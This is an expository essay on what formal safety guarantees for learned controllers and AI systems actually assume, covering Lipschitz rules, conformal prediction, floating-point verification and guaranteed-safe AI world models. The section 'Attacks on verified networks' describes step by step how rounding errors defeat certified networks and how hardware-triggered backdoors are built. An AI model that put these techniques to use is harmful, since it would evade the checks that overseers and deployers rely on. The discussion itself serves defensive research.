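With y = 1, E = 0.1, L = 3 and h = 0, every setting within 0.3 of x is allowed. If L and E are right, they are all certain to be safe. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which allowed setting to try next, so a poor choice of kernel or β can slow the search but can't make it unsafe.

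For the kernel above, justifying B also justifies L = B/ℓ, but knowing L does not provide a B, so the Lipschitz assumption is weaker. It is also easier to discuss with an engineer because it concerns a rate of change rather than an abstract norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving the Lipschitz bound from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave users to judge each case.

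On the other hand, the rule needs a hard limit on the noise, while the Gaussian process bound also allows normally distributed noise. The experiments in the table used an L computed from the true test functions and increased by 10%. They show that the rule works well when L is right, but not that people can find the right L.

A controller's performance can also change extremely sharply near the edge of stability. Tokmak and colleagues give the example x(t+1) = ax(t), which converges to zero for a = 0.9999 and grows without bound for a = 1.0001. Over a trial of 100,000 steps, an initial deviation of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 in the first case and grows to about 22,000 in the second. A performance measure based on the final deviation would have a Lipschitz constant of at least 110 million, and the rule would then allow almost no new settings. The Lipschitz rule is an improvement, but justifying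 L remains as open a problem as it was for the grid argument.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bounds a model's error without a kernel or a smoothness assumption. Engineers compare a finished model's predictions with 99 new measurements and sort the errors by size. The 95th smallest error becomes the margin, and the next error will be within this margin with probability at least 95%.

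To see why, add the next error to the other 99 and suppose that no two are equal. If all orderings of the 100 errors are equally likely, the next error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 100. It is within the margin exactly when at most 94 of the old errors are smaller, that is, when its rank is 95 or lower. The probability of this is 95/100, and ties can only raise it.

The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the errors does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. The model need not be accurate, but an inaccurate one gives a wide margin.

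The 95% is an average over calibration sets and new cases. If 5% of trips are on wet roads, the margin could fail on every one of them and still reach 95% overall. The 95% also applies to a single prediction, so the chance of at least one failure grows over a trip. To cover a whole trip, engineers can record 99 trips and use the largest error in each as its score. The margin then covers the entire next trip with probability 95%, provided the trips are exchangeable.

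A controller that reacts to its own predictions can break this assumption. For example, a robot might predict where pedestrians will walk and plan its path around them. During calibration it passes people at a distance of 2 m, and its errors are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 m, which gives a margin of about 0.19 m. With this margin, the planner lets the robot pass at 0.5 m. At that distance people step aside unpredictably, and the errors are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8 m, so the margin covers only 24% of them. Recalibrating at this distance gives a margin of 0.76 m, which makes the robot keep farther away and changes the errors again. The calibration data are valid only if they were collected with the same controller and margin that will be used afterward.

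### A quadrotor in the wind

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) combines conformal prediction with a Lipschitz bound. While the robot is moving, a neural network learns the part of the dynamics that the known equations leave out, such as the force of the wind. A conformal margin D limits the network's error, and the controller must satisfy a barrier condition for every force within that margin. The network finishes retraining about twice a second, and the margin changes ten times a second.

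Pan and colleagues acknowledge that successive errors in flight are not exchangeable, because the errors are correlated and the wind changes, so they give recent errors more weight. This helps if conditions change slowly, but the full coverage guarantee holds only if someone can bound how much the distribution of errors shifts.

The unmodeled force itself can't be measured. Two recorded states reveal only its average effect between them, so a limit on the force at any one moment requires an assumption about how fast it changes. Pan and colleagues derive the margin

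D = (L_t l_t + L_h l_h)/2 + (L_h + 2)q,

where q is the conformal limit on the error of the predicted state. L_t and L_h are Lipschitz constants of the true and the learned unmodeled part, and l_t and l_h limit how fast the real and the predicted state can move. The network's weights give a bound on L_h, but L_t depends on the wind.

The time scales also don't match, because the proof compares states a full time unit apart while the algorithm measures prediction errors over intervals of about 0.01 s. Suppose a steady wind accelerates the robot by 1 m/s² and the network predicts no wind. Both Lipschitz constants are then zero. After 0.01 s the predicted velocity is wrong by 0.01 m/s, so q ≈ 0.01 and D ≈ 0.02, a fiftieth of the true error of 1 m/s². For predictions over Δ seconds, q/Δ must replace the term 2q. Here q/Δ is 100q, although the first term shrinks.

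Most of the tests used a simpler margin, which treats the average force over each short interval as the force at one moment. In simulation, Pan and colleagues aimed for only 60% coverage because a higher level made the controller too cautious at the start. Actual coverage was between 57% and 82%, with no collisions. The margin from the formula gave up to 99% coverage but kept the robot more than 1 m from the obstacles on average, compared with less than 0.8 m for the simpler margin.

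They then flew a 38 g quadrotor in a wind of 7.6 m/s, with a coverage target of 90% and a required distance of 1 m from the centers of two obstacles. All four versions of their controller came too close for between 0.4% and 1.4% of the flight. Two adaptive controllers without neural networks did so 53% of the time. A cautious controller that did not learn did so 0.06% of the time, but it generally kept farther away. The new method clearly improves on the other adaptive ones, but 90% coverage at each moment provides no useful guarantee for a whole flight when the controller makes a new decision a hundred times a second.

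### Scenario bounds and what "confidence" means

Another approach bounds how often a certificate's conditions fail instead of how large an error can be. Suppose the conditions fail at more than a fraction ε of all states. The chance that N independent random states all pass the check is then less than (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 1% and N = 2,062, this chance is below one in a billion. The bound does not depend on the number of state variables, so the method can be used on systems far too large to check with a grid.

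The calculation requires the certificate to be fixed before the samples are drawn. Using the samples to help choose the certificate requires more of them, because the chosen certificate may fit them by luck. Kong and colleagues use the bound N ≥ 2(ln(1/δ) + d)/ε, where d is related to the number of adjustable parameters. With d = 50, ε = 1% and δ = one in a billion, N is about 14,100. This bound applies to convex optimization problems, and training a whole neural network is not one, so they train the network first, then freeze all layers except the last and optimize that one on the samples. This second step was necessary because the certificates from the first failed on at least one sampled state in every test.

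Statisticians call such results probably approximately correct, or PAC. "Approximately" refers to ε, the fraction of states where the conditions may fail. "Probably" refers to δ, the chance that the samples drawn were misleading. The confidence 1 − δ is therefore a property of the sampling procedure, not the probability that the machine is safe. Raising it takes relatively few extra samples. For a fixed certificate and ε = 1%, lowering δ from 5% to one in a billion increases the number of samples needed from 299 to 2,062. Reducing ε tenfold takes about ten times as many samples.

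The fraction ε is measured under the distribution that produced the samples, which is usually uniform, but a machine in operation does not visit states uniformly. Even a tiny bad region can affect the machine constantly if it surrounds the state where the machine spends most of its time.

The samples also have to be independent. A flight recorded at 100 Hz yields 2,062 states in 21 seconds, but all of them are recorded in the same wind and on the same battery charge. With respect to conditions like these, the whole flight is closer to a single sample.

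Kong and colleagues assume the equations are known, so their result does not bound model error. Engineers could apply the same reasoning to a learned model by starting the real machine at random states and checking that each prediction is within e. This would show that the error is at most e in all but a small fraction of cases. A certificate that needs this bound to hold everywhere also requires a Lipschitz constant to cover the remaining cases, so it combines statistical and Lipschitz guarantees, which Samari and colleagues list separately in their survey.

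### The assumption in each method

| Method | Guarantee if the assumption holds | Untested assumption | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with a given B | Error at most βσ(x) at all states at once, with probability 1 − δ | The unknown function suits the kernel and its norm is at most B | Use a Lipschitz rule for safety and the Gaussian process only for choosing experiments |
| Gaussian process with B estimated from data | The same, with a lower overall probability | The real function's norm is distributed like those of the random functions | Repeat the estimate with other ways of generating functions and use the largest B |
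| Lipschitz rule | Every allowed setting is safe | L and the noise limit E are large enough | Derive both from physics, and keep trials short near the edge of stability |
| Conformal prediction | Next error within the margin with probability 95%, on average | The next error is exchangeable with the calibration errors | Calibrate on whole trips with the final controller, and again after every change |
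| Conformal margin with a Lipschitz term | Unmodeled force within D at a given moment, with probability 1 − α | Exchangeability, and a limit on how fast the force changes | Match the formula to the actual prediction interval, and measure how fast the force changes |
| Scenario bound | Condition holds except on a fraction ε, with confidence 1 − δ | Samples are independent and represent actual use | Sample from real operation, and check the most visited region with a verifier |

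## The verifier, the arithmetic and the machine

Lipschitz constants, noise models and statistical bounds describe the physical system. A guarantee also relies on the computer that checks the proof and the one that runs the controller. In the braking example, this part of the trust base consists of the verifier and the assumptions about sensing, timing and arithmetic (A4 to A6).

### From the proof to the brakes

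The table follows the braking filter from its proof to the moving car, using the earlier values of 20 m/s, b = 8 m/s², A = 3 m/s² and T = 0.1 s.

| Stage | What the guarantee assumes | What a failure could do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs | An unsafe filter gets a certificate |
| Arithmetic | The computed msd(T) equals the formula's value | With 32-bit numbers, the braking point moves by less than 0.01 mm |
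| Compiler | The machine code computes the formula as written | The filter passes a request it should block |
| Processor | Every instruction does what the manual describes | One flipped bit turns a stored gap of 20 m into 320 m |
| Timing | At most 0.1 s passes between decisions | After a single interval of 0.2 s, the car hits the obstacle at 6.7 m/s |
| Sensors | The measured gap is the true gap | If the reading is 1 m too long, the car hits the obstacle at 4 m/s |

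Rounding hardly matters here, because the formula needs only about a dozen operations and a margin of one millimeter covers all their errors. A missed deadline is far more serious. Suppose the gap is 27.8 m, the smallest at which the filter may allow full acceleration. If the filter allows it and then takes 0.2 s to decide again, the car will by then be moving at 20.6 m/s and need 26.5 m to stop, with only 23.7 m left.

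Rounding matters more when engineers verify the network itself, as Teuber and colleagues did for cruise control, instead of filtering its requests. A large network performs millions of operations for each output. The verifier is often a large numerical solver that also rounds its results, unlike the small core of KeYmaera X.

### The order of additions

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, and round after every operation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1000, because 1004 rounds down to 1000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1000 + 8, and the exact answer of 1008 rounds up to 1010.

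The same happens with a 64-bit floating-point number, which has 53 significant binary digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes out as 0 when calculated from left to right, although 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1.

Each neuron in a network adds up many weighted inputs. A simple program on an ordinary processor adds them from left to right. A graphics chip splits the sum among many small processors and then combines the partial sums. The grouping depends on the chip, the software library and how many inputs the network processes at once, and it can change from run to run. So the same network can give different outputs for the same input on different hardware. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change a decision when two options score almost equally.

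Most verifiers analyze the network as a function on exact real numbers. Many account for their own rounding, but only to ensure that their bounds contain the exact output. Szász and colleagues prove that such bounds can miss outputs that a real machine produces. Even interval arithmetic that rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up can miss them, because it follows one order of additions, and for some inputs another order gives a result outside the computed range.

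### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, broke guarantees for networks that they had trained in the usual way to resist attacks. The networks classified handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and small color photographs (CIFAR10). The property to verify was that no change of up to 0.1 in any pixel of a digit, on a scale from 0 to 1, alters the answer. For photographs the limit was 2/255. They used MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed either to prove the property or to find a counterexample. The attack has three steps:

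1. Darken an image until MIPVerify only just certifies it, so that darkening it by a further ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted change that brings this image closest to a wrong answer.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of pixels, staying within the permitted limit, until rounding tips the network into the wrong answer.

They tried 32 images from each data set on five implementations of the network's calculations and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 16 with digits and 66 with photographs. They succeeded at least once against every implementation on each data set, and most often against the one that used Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, where they succeeded in 32 of 64 cases. Many attempts failed because MIPVerify ran out of time before the search got close enough to the edge.

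The darkened images are artificial, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports wrong answers within the certified distance of unaltered test images too.

An attacker who also chooses the network can do much more. CROWN, a more conservative verifier, certified none of the darkened digits. But Jia and Rinard built a network in which one neuron is exactly at its threshold. In exact arithmetic the neuron never activates, so CROWN certified the network, but rounding activated the neuron in all five implementations. The attack in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori and colleagues, 2021) instead exploits rounding in the verifier's own solver. When Szász and colleagues repeated that attack, it worked on three of the eight verifier set-ups on which they could test it.

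Szász and colleagues went further and hid a backdoor triggered by the machine running the network rather than by the image. One version contains a neuron that adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³, and then subtracts 2⁵³, which gives 512. If the machine adds 2⁵³ first, every 1 disappears in rounding and the result is 0, which makes the network misclassify nearly everything. Another version depends on numerical precision. With the same weights, it classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

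A third network, with a different sum, reacted to the software library, the chip and even the number of images processed together:

| Accuracy of one network | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, graphics chip | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, ordinary processor | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, graphics chip | 0.11% | 98.11% |

All ten verifier set-ups detected this backdoor, because exact arithmetic triggers it too, but they all missed the precision backdoor and the one with 512 ones.

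The backdoors need an attacker, weights as large as 2⁵³, and some knowledge of the target machine, so these results don't mean that a typical trained network changes its behavior when moved to another chip. The backdoor with 512 ones did not activate in any of the eight environments tested. Szász and colleagues still think verifiers should catch it, because it is hard to list every order of additions that a complicated machine might use. This is reasonable for a network from an untrusted source. For engineers who trained their own network, the more relevant danger is the one Jia and Rinard found, a proof that succeeds by a very small margin.

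### Remedies for rounding

An obvious remedy is to verify slightly more than necessary, for example changes of up to 0.1 when only 0.09999 matters. Jia and Rinard warn that this gives no guarantee, because nobody has shown that the extra 0.00001 exceeds the error, and an attacker can scale a network's outputs to enlarge it. They discuss three sounder options:

- **Exact arithmetic.** The verifier can calculate with fractions instead of rounded numbers. But its result then holds only for a deployed network that also calculates exactly, and they knew of no deep-learning library that offers this.
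- **Directed rounding.** The verifier can round every bound in the cautious direction and include the errors of the deployed network. This is more practical, but it depends on how that network does its sums, so a switch to Winograd convolution can invalidate the proof.
- **Quantization.** Designers can restrict weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps. If both are multiples of 0.1, every exact sum of products is a multiple of 0.01. A computed sum of 0.3700021 can then only stand for 0.37, provided the error is known to be below 0.005. Rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error and with it the effect of the order.

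*Getting a-Round Guarantees* cites earlier work showing that a result for a floating-point network may not hold for its quantized version, so quantization has to come before verification.

Szász and colleagues do not offer a complete solution, but they expect that a practical verifier will need strong assumptions about the machine, preferably that it performs additions in a fixed order that the verifier can follow exactly.

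Numerical analysis also provides an error bound for ordinary sums that holds for every order of addition. The error in adding n numbers is at most about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, about 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers. For 100 such numbers whose absolute values add up to 10, the bound is 0.00006. For the backdoor neuron with 512 ones, in 64-bit arithmetic, the bound is about 1,000, so a verifier that used it would not rule out an output of 0.

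A controller's certificate can allow for such an error as it would for a disturbance. Suppose rounding in all layers together changes the action by at most 0.001. In the earlier grid example, with L_f = 1.2 and L_V = 2, V at the next state changes by at most 2 × 1.2 × 0.001 = 0.0024. The margin of 0.05 covers this if the grid spacing shrinks from 0.0043 to 0.0041. This is a small change, but somebody has to derive the 0.001 bound for the actual machine and include it in the proof.

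### Where verified software fails

Ordinary software has a longer record of what goes wrong after a proof. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that coordinate data across several servers. Through code review and testing, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. Three were in the specifications, two were in the verification tools, and none were in the protocols that the proofs covered.

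So the proofs were correct, and the bugs came from violated assumptions, mostly where verified code meets unverified code. Because the bugs cluster at these boundaries, they are also easier to look for. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit for testing the boundaries that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar, more recent case. The program was an implementation of zlib, a widely used compression format, written and verified in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Fuzzing, which means running a program on masses of generated inputs, revealed a buffer overflow (a write beyond the end of a block of memory) in Lean's runtime. The runtime is the supporting code that every Lean program uses, and the proof assumed it was correct.

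The seL4 kernel's stated assumptions, listed in the opening section, concern the same kind of boundary. Direct memory access, for instance, lets a device such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty card could overwrite the kernel's data even if every verified instruction works as proved. Engineers can restrict the card with extra hardware, but they then rely on that hardware and its configuration. Because the assumptions are listed explicitly, engineers at least know what to check.

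Proofs can also replace some of these assumptions, as they did for seL4's compiler. Other projects verify the machine code directly. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes doing this for a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. A compiler bug can't invalidate such a proof, because the proof is about the code the compiler produced. The proof still needs a model of the processor, and the x86 instruction set is notably hard to model.

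Such models usually assume that the processor never malfunctions. LAPSE, a framework by Averill, Buzzetti and colleagues (2026), includes hardware faults in the model, so a proof also covers runs in which they occur. The user still has to choose which faults to allow, much as an engineer must choose the bound on a random disturbance.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

For most software, these questions used to have little practical importance because a proof took experts years. That changed with the work described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published on October 22, 2026. In a collaboration with the company Theorem, Anthropic's AI model Claude took a few weeks to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

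The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. Each fuzz test sends generated inputs to one entry point of a library and fails if something goes wrong. The researchers turned these tests into formal specifications, which replace "no failure on the inputs tried" with "no failure on any permitted input." EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the resulting property. The program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into their code). Claude proved this for 239 entry points, under the following conditions:

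- The input is smaller than 64 MB.
- The program is a compiled binary for RISC-V, an open processor design, and processor and program behave as the RISC-V model describes.
- It runs as a single thread and contains all the library code it needs, instead of loading some of it at run time.
- Linux behaves as in the model, and the program has a fixed amount of memory.

The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not replace the proof. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A binary with 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. Nobody has to read the proofs, because the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq,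 the small part that determines whether a proof is valid, checked them against the specifications.

While attempting the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. The fixes are perhaps the most immediate benefit, since they help every user of a library, including those whose computers don't match the model.

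OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking (loading library code at run time) and misbehaving hardware as risks that the proofs leave out. The proof about the RISC-V binary also doesn't carry over directly to most PCs and servers, because they use other processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code. Where Claude had to fix a library first, the proof covers only the repaired version and doesn't protect anyone who still runs the old one. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications it could not prove and previously unpublished trusted components, and has invited others to check them.

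A program can also satisfy the no-crash property and still do the wrong thing. For example, a compression library can silently return the wrong file and exit normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as conflicts with the implicit rules of how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Someone has to write those rules down before a verifier can rule out logic bugs.

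In some cases the rules already exist. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib implementation meets RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. It then wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matches a formal description of CPython, the standard interpreter. But that description is a model of CPython, so the researchers compared Claude's interpreter with CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences, in roughly 850 programs, were known edge cases. This is good evidence that the description is accurate, but it comes from testing, like the evidence for the equations that describe a car.

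### When proofs become cheap

People may have to check only a small part of such a project by hand. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's system of the same name to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, again at the level of machine code. The system's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor rules. A proof of the wrong statement can get through only if there is a mistake in those 26,000 lines.

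Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (13%) from a collection of OpenAI's mathematical results did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. These errors occurred in mathematics, where the intended statement is usually much clearer than it is for software. Gunton describes a similar problem with Lean proofs about the components of SP1 Hypercube, a virtual RISC-V processor. The proofs established strong properties for some parts of the system, but people later found gaps beyond the known limitations.

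In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude that "the bottleneck has moved to specification, modeling, and choosing the right abstractions." They still consider AI-written proofs an excellent way to find bugs, because writing a formal model forces people and AI systems to state their assumptions. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is also optimistic about the technology but complains that people mean very different things by "formally verified." An engineer who hears the phrase should ask for the theorem and its assumptions.

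For learned controllers, faster proofs could make it practical to replace a convenient model with a more realistic one. The delayed brakes, for example, required a new term in the equations and therefore a new proof. If that proof takes an afternoon instead of a year, engineers are more likely to make the change. They could also prove the car safe under several models and see which assumptions matter most.

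But they would still have to measure the delay. Wet roads, worn brakes and other drivers don't come with an official description to build a model from, the way processors do. The British programme Safeguarded AI would need much larger models with the same problem, and a wrong line in one of them may be far harder to notice than a car that stops too late.

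## Proving advanced AI safe against a world model

The braking filter's proof needed only a few equations for position and speed. An AI system that designs medicines or runs a power grid affects far more, so a proof about its effects needs a much larger model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes how people could build such a model and prove an AI system safe against it. Its 17 authors include Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who set out the conditional form of such proofs in 2015, and Clark Barrett, who worked on the ACAS Xu proofs.

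### Three components and a definition

The approach has three components, each with a counterpart in a controller proof:

- The world model, which describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, takes the place of the dynamics model f.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks the AI system against the specification in the world model, and produces a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

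In the formal definition, a policy π chooses an action, possibly at random, based on everything the AI system has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a world state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, for example the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes or bounds this number, which must lie in a permitted range.

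Dalrymple and colleagues call a system "guaranteed safe" only if it meets three criteria. The specification has to reflect the risks that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The verifier has to give a quantitative guarantee relative to the world model. The world model has to cover all future effects that matter to the specification, erring on the side of allowing too much where feasible. A system can therefore have a valid proof and still fail the definition if its world model leaves out a relevant effect.

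"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models in levels by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Moving up a level also changes what people have to trust.

| Level | World model | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design | That training covered everything that matters |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Predictions that nobody can inspect |
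| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to models that people have proposed | The learning process and the tests |
| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps written with AI help, that human experts have fully audited | The experts' knowledge and attention |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the fundamental laws of physics | Those laws, and data about the starting conditions |
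| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world | Nothing about the surroundings |

Level 5 works only for narrow specifications. A program can add two numbers correctly whatever happens around it, but no program can be harmless in every possible world, because in some of them a person dies whenever a computer prints the number 4. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest mixing levels, with stronger models for sensors and weaker ones for social effects. A guarantee that depends on both is only as reliable as the weaker model.

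"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also ranks verifiers, and treats a strong guarantee as possible only if the verifier can at least quantify how much of the range of possible cases it has covered. The verifier is the component that has advanced most since 2024, as the AI-written proofs for 123 software libraries show. The world model and the specification are harder to automate.

### Sound abstraction

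Level 4 needs a precise definition of when a simple model is faithful to a complicated system. Let X be the set of detailed states, and let f be the rule by which they change. Let A be a set of simplified states with its own rule g, and let a be the relation that links each detailed state to the simplified states that describe it. The simplified model is a sound abstraction if

f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g,

where each side is read from left to right. On the left, the detailed system takes a step and a describes the result. On the right, a describes the starting state and the simplified model takes a step. The symbol ⪯ means that the right-hand side has to allow everything that the left-hand side can produce.

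Suppose the detailed state of a server room is its exact temperature, and the model distinguishes only cool (below 20 °C), warm (20 to 30 °C) and hot (above 30 °C). In the model, a cool room is either cool or warm one minute later. If the real room goes from 19.8 to 20.6 °C in that minute, the left-hand side gives "warm" and the right-hand side gives "cool or warm", so the condition holds. It holds for every cool room if the temperature never rises by more than 10 degrees a minute. If a fire can raise it by 15 degrees, the left-hand side can give "hot", and the model is unsound. (The example uses sets of outcomes. In the formula, f and g return probabilities.)

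If the model is sound and never reaches "hot", the room never does either. The widened models of the robot arm and the wet brakes relied on the same idea, but engineers could only check those models against measurements. At Level 4, f consists of equations from physics, so someone can prove that the abstraction is sound relative to those equations.

Dalrymple and colleagues call this approach very ambitious, mainly because it would take an immense amount of computation. They suggest building the model in layers, as scientists treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physics is next revised. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are reliable in known domains, and that the specification can require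 the system to stay within those domains. That answer is convincing. Engineers still calculate braking distances with Newton's equations, because Einstein's revision made no practical difference to cars. A proof is much more likely to fail because the modelers left out a hazard, such as a fire, than because the physics is wrong.

### People as sets of possible behavior

Many specifications concern people, whose behavior nobody has equations for. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior can be both understandable and highly accurate, and point out that such a model would itself be a human-level AI. They propose using nondeterminism instead, so that the world model specifies a set of possible behaviors for each person. The braking proof treated the learned controller's requests the same way.

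A behavior in the set may involve chance, which is one reason the world model returns a set of probability distributions rather than one. Suppose a delivery robot has a 1% risk of an accident if people nearby watch where they are going, and a 3% risk if they are looking at their phones. If the model allows both cases without assigning them probabilities, the verifier can guarantee only that the risk is at most 3%. Uncertainty without assigned probabilities is called Knightian, as opposed to Bayesian uncertainty, which has them.

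A world model that allows a large set of behaviors is easy to defend but makes useful guarantees hard to prove. For example, the earlier car, which brakes at 8 m/s², might pass pedestrians walking 1 m from its side. The model allows them to move in any direction at up to 3 m/s, and the specification requires the car to be standing still if anyone touches it. A pedestrian can reach the car in a third of a second, during which the car can slow by only about 2.7 m/s. Even with instant reactions, it would have to pass every busy sidewalk at less than 10 km/h.

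To let the car drive faster, designers have to exclude some behaviors. In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, Manheim does this with the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and aims only to prove that a car does not cause accidents. The essay originally claimed that if cars follow these rules, they have accidents only when their sensors are wrong. A reader objected that roads can be slippery and that pedestrians don't follow the rules. In later edits, Manheim excluded pedestrians who jump out where there is no crosswalk, other illegal acts, meteors and lightning.

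The computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who thinks nobody can prove safety in an open world, replied that researchers should call the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measure progress by how much they reduce the assumptions. Manheim agreed and changed the essay's title. The name would also suit proofs about controllers.

### Proofs for the whole infrastructure

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had proposed the most ambitious version the year before. They want proofs to control what software, machines and institutions can do, because even a superintelligent AI can't prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Their plan combines several elements:

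- Proof-carrying code is software that can supply a proof that it meets its specification.
- Provably compliant hardware is hardware with a proof that it meets its own specification. Examples are a graphics chip that refuses to run code without a proof and a plane that refuses to fly into buildings.
- Provable contracts are rules that secure hardware checks before a physical action, such as a drone's takeoff.
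- Provable meta-contracts control how people can change the other contracts, for instance by a vote.

Tegmark and Omohundro describe a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it and spreads it with drones. Under their plan, the design program, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each work only with a proof of safety. They would apply the plan first to nuclear weapons, biological laboratories and the chips that run advanced AI. They expect most of the deployed programs to be ordinary code that AI systems have written or extracted from neural networks, since the networks themselves are too messy to verify.

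Tegmark and Omohundro's central argument is valid, but "provably impossible" means impossible in the model, and the model's assumptions can be false. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The false assumption can also be much simpler. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that for 15 years the code that was supposed to prevent an unauthorized launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that the missiles launch only with the correct code would have been valid, but it would have ruled out an unauthorized launch only on the assumption that nobody unauthorized could guess the code.

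### The same assumptions on a larger scale

The assumptions behind a controller proof all have counterparts in a proof about advanced AI.

| Assumption | For a controller | For advanced AI | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | The equations of motion, or a function fitted to data | A model of everything relevant that the AI's outputs can affect | The model leaves out a side effect of a drug |
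| Smoothness | A Lipschitz constant limits how quickly nearby states move apart | Small errors about the present don't grow into large errors about the future | A tiny error in today's weather data spoils a forecast |
| Noise | Disturbances have a known bound or distribution | Unknown influences and people's behavior stay within the sets that the model allows | Someone does something that the modelers excluded |
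| Sensing | The measured gap and speed are the true ones | The available data limit the present state of the world tightly enough | A patient has an allergy that no record mentions |
| Specification | Zero speed at or past the obstacle | A formula for harm | The formula permits something that people consider harmful |

The assumptions about timing, arithmetic and the verifier itself carry over with little change.

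The specification becomes much harder to write. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for a British research programme, gives an example. The verifier compares two futures with the same unknown influences, one in which the AI controller acts and one in which it does nothing. The probability that someone is harmed when the controller acts, but would not have been harmed if it did nothing, must be below 1 in 10,000.

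If the baseline is the AI doing nothing, the AI is not responsible for accidents that would have happened anyway. But if the AI already runs a power grid, doing nothing could cause a blackout that harms everyone. In that case, nobody is harmed only when the AI acts, so every controller meets the specification, even a terrible one. Designers could use the previous control system as the baseline instead, but they would first have to notice the problem.

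Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a different definition, in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. To apply this, people have to choose the default and assign a value to every outcome. Dalrymple and colleagues regard the definition as a starting point and say that using it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly," a challenge.

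### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model doesn't solve the safety problem: "you've just moved it around a bit." Someone still has to show that the model matches reality well enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather have researchers study specific threats directly.

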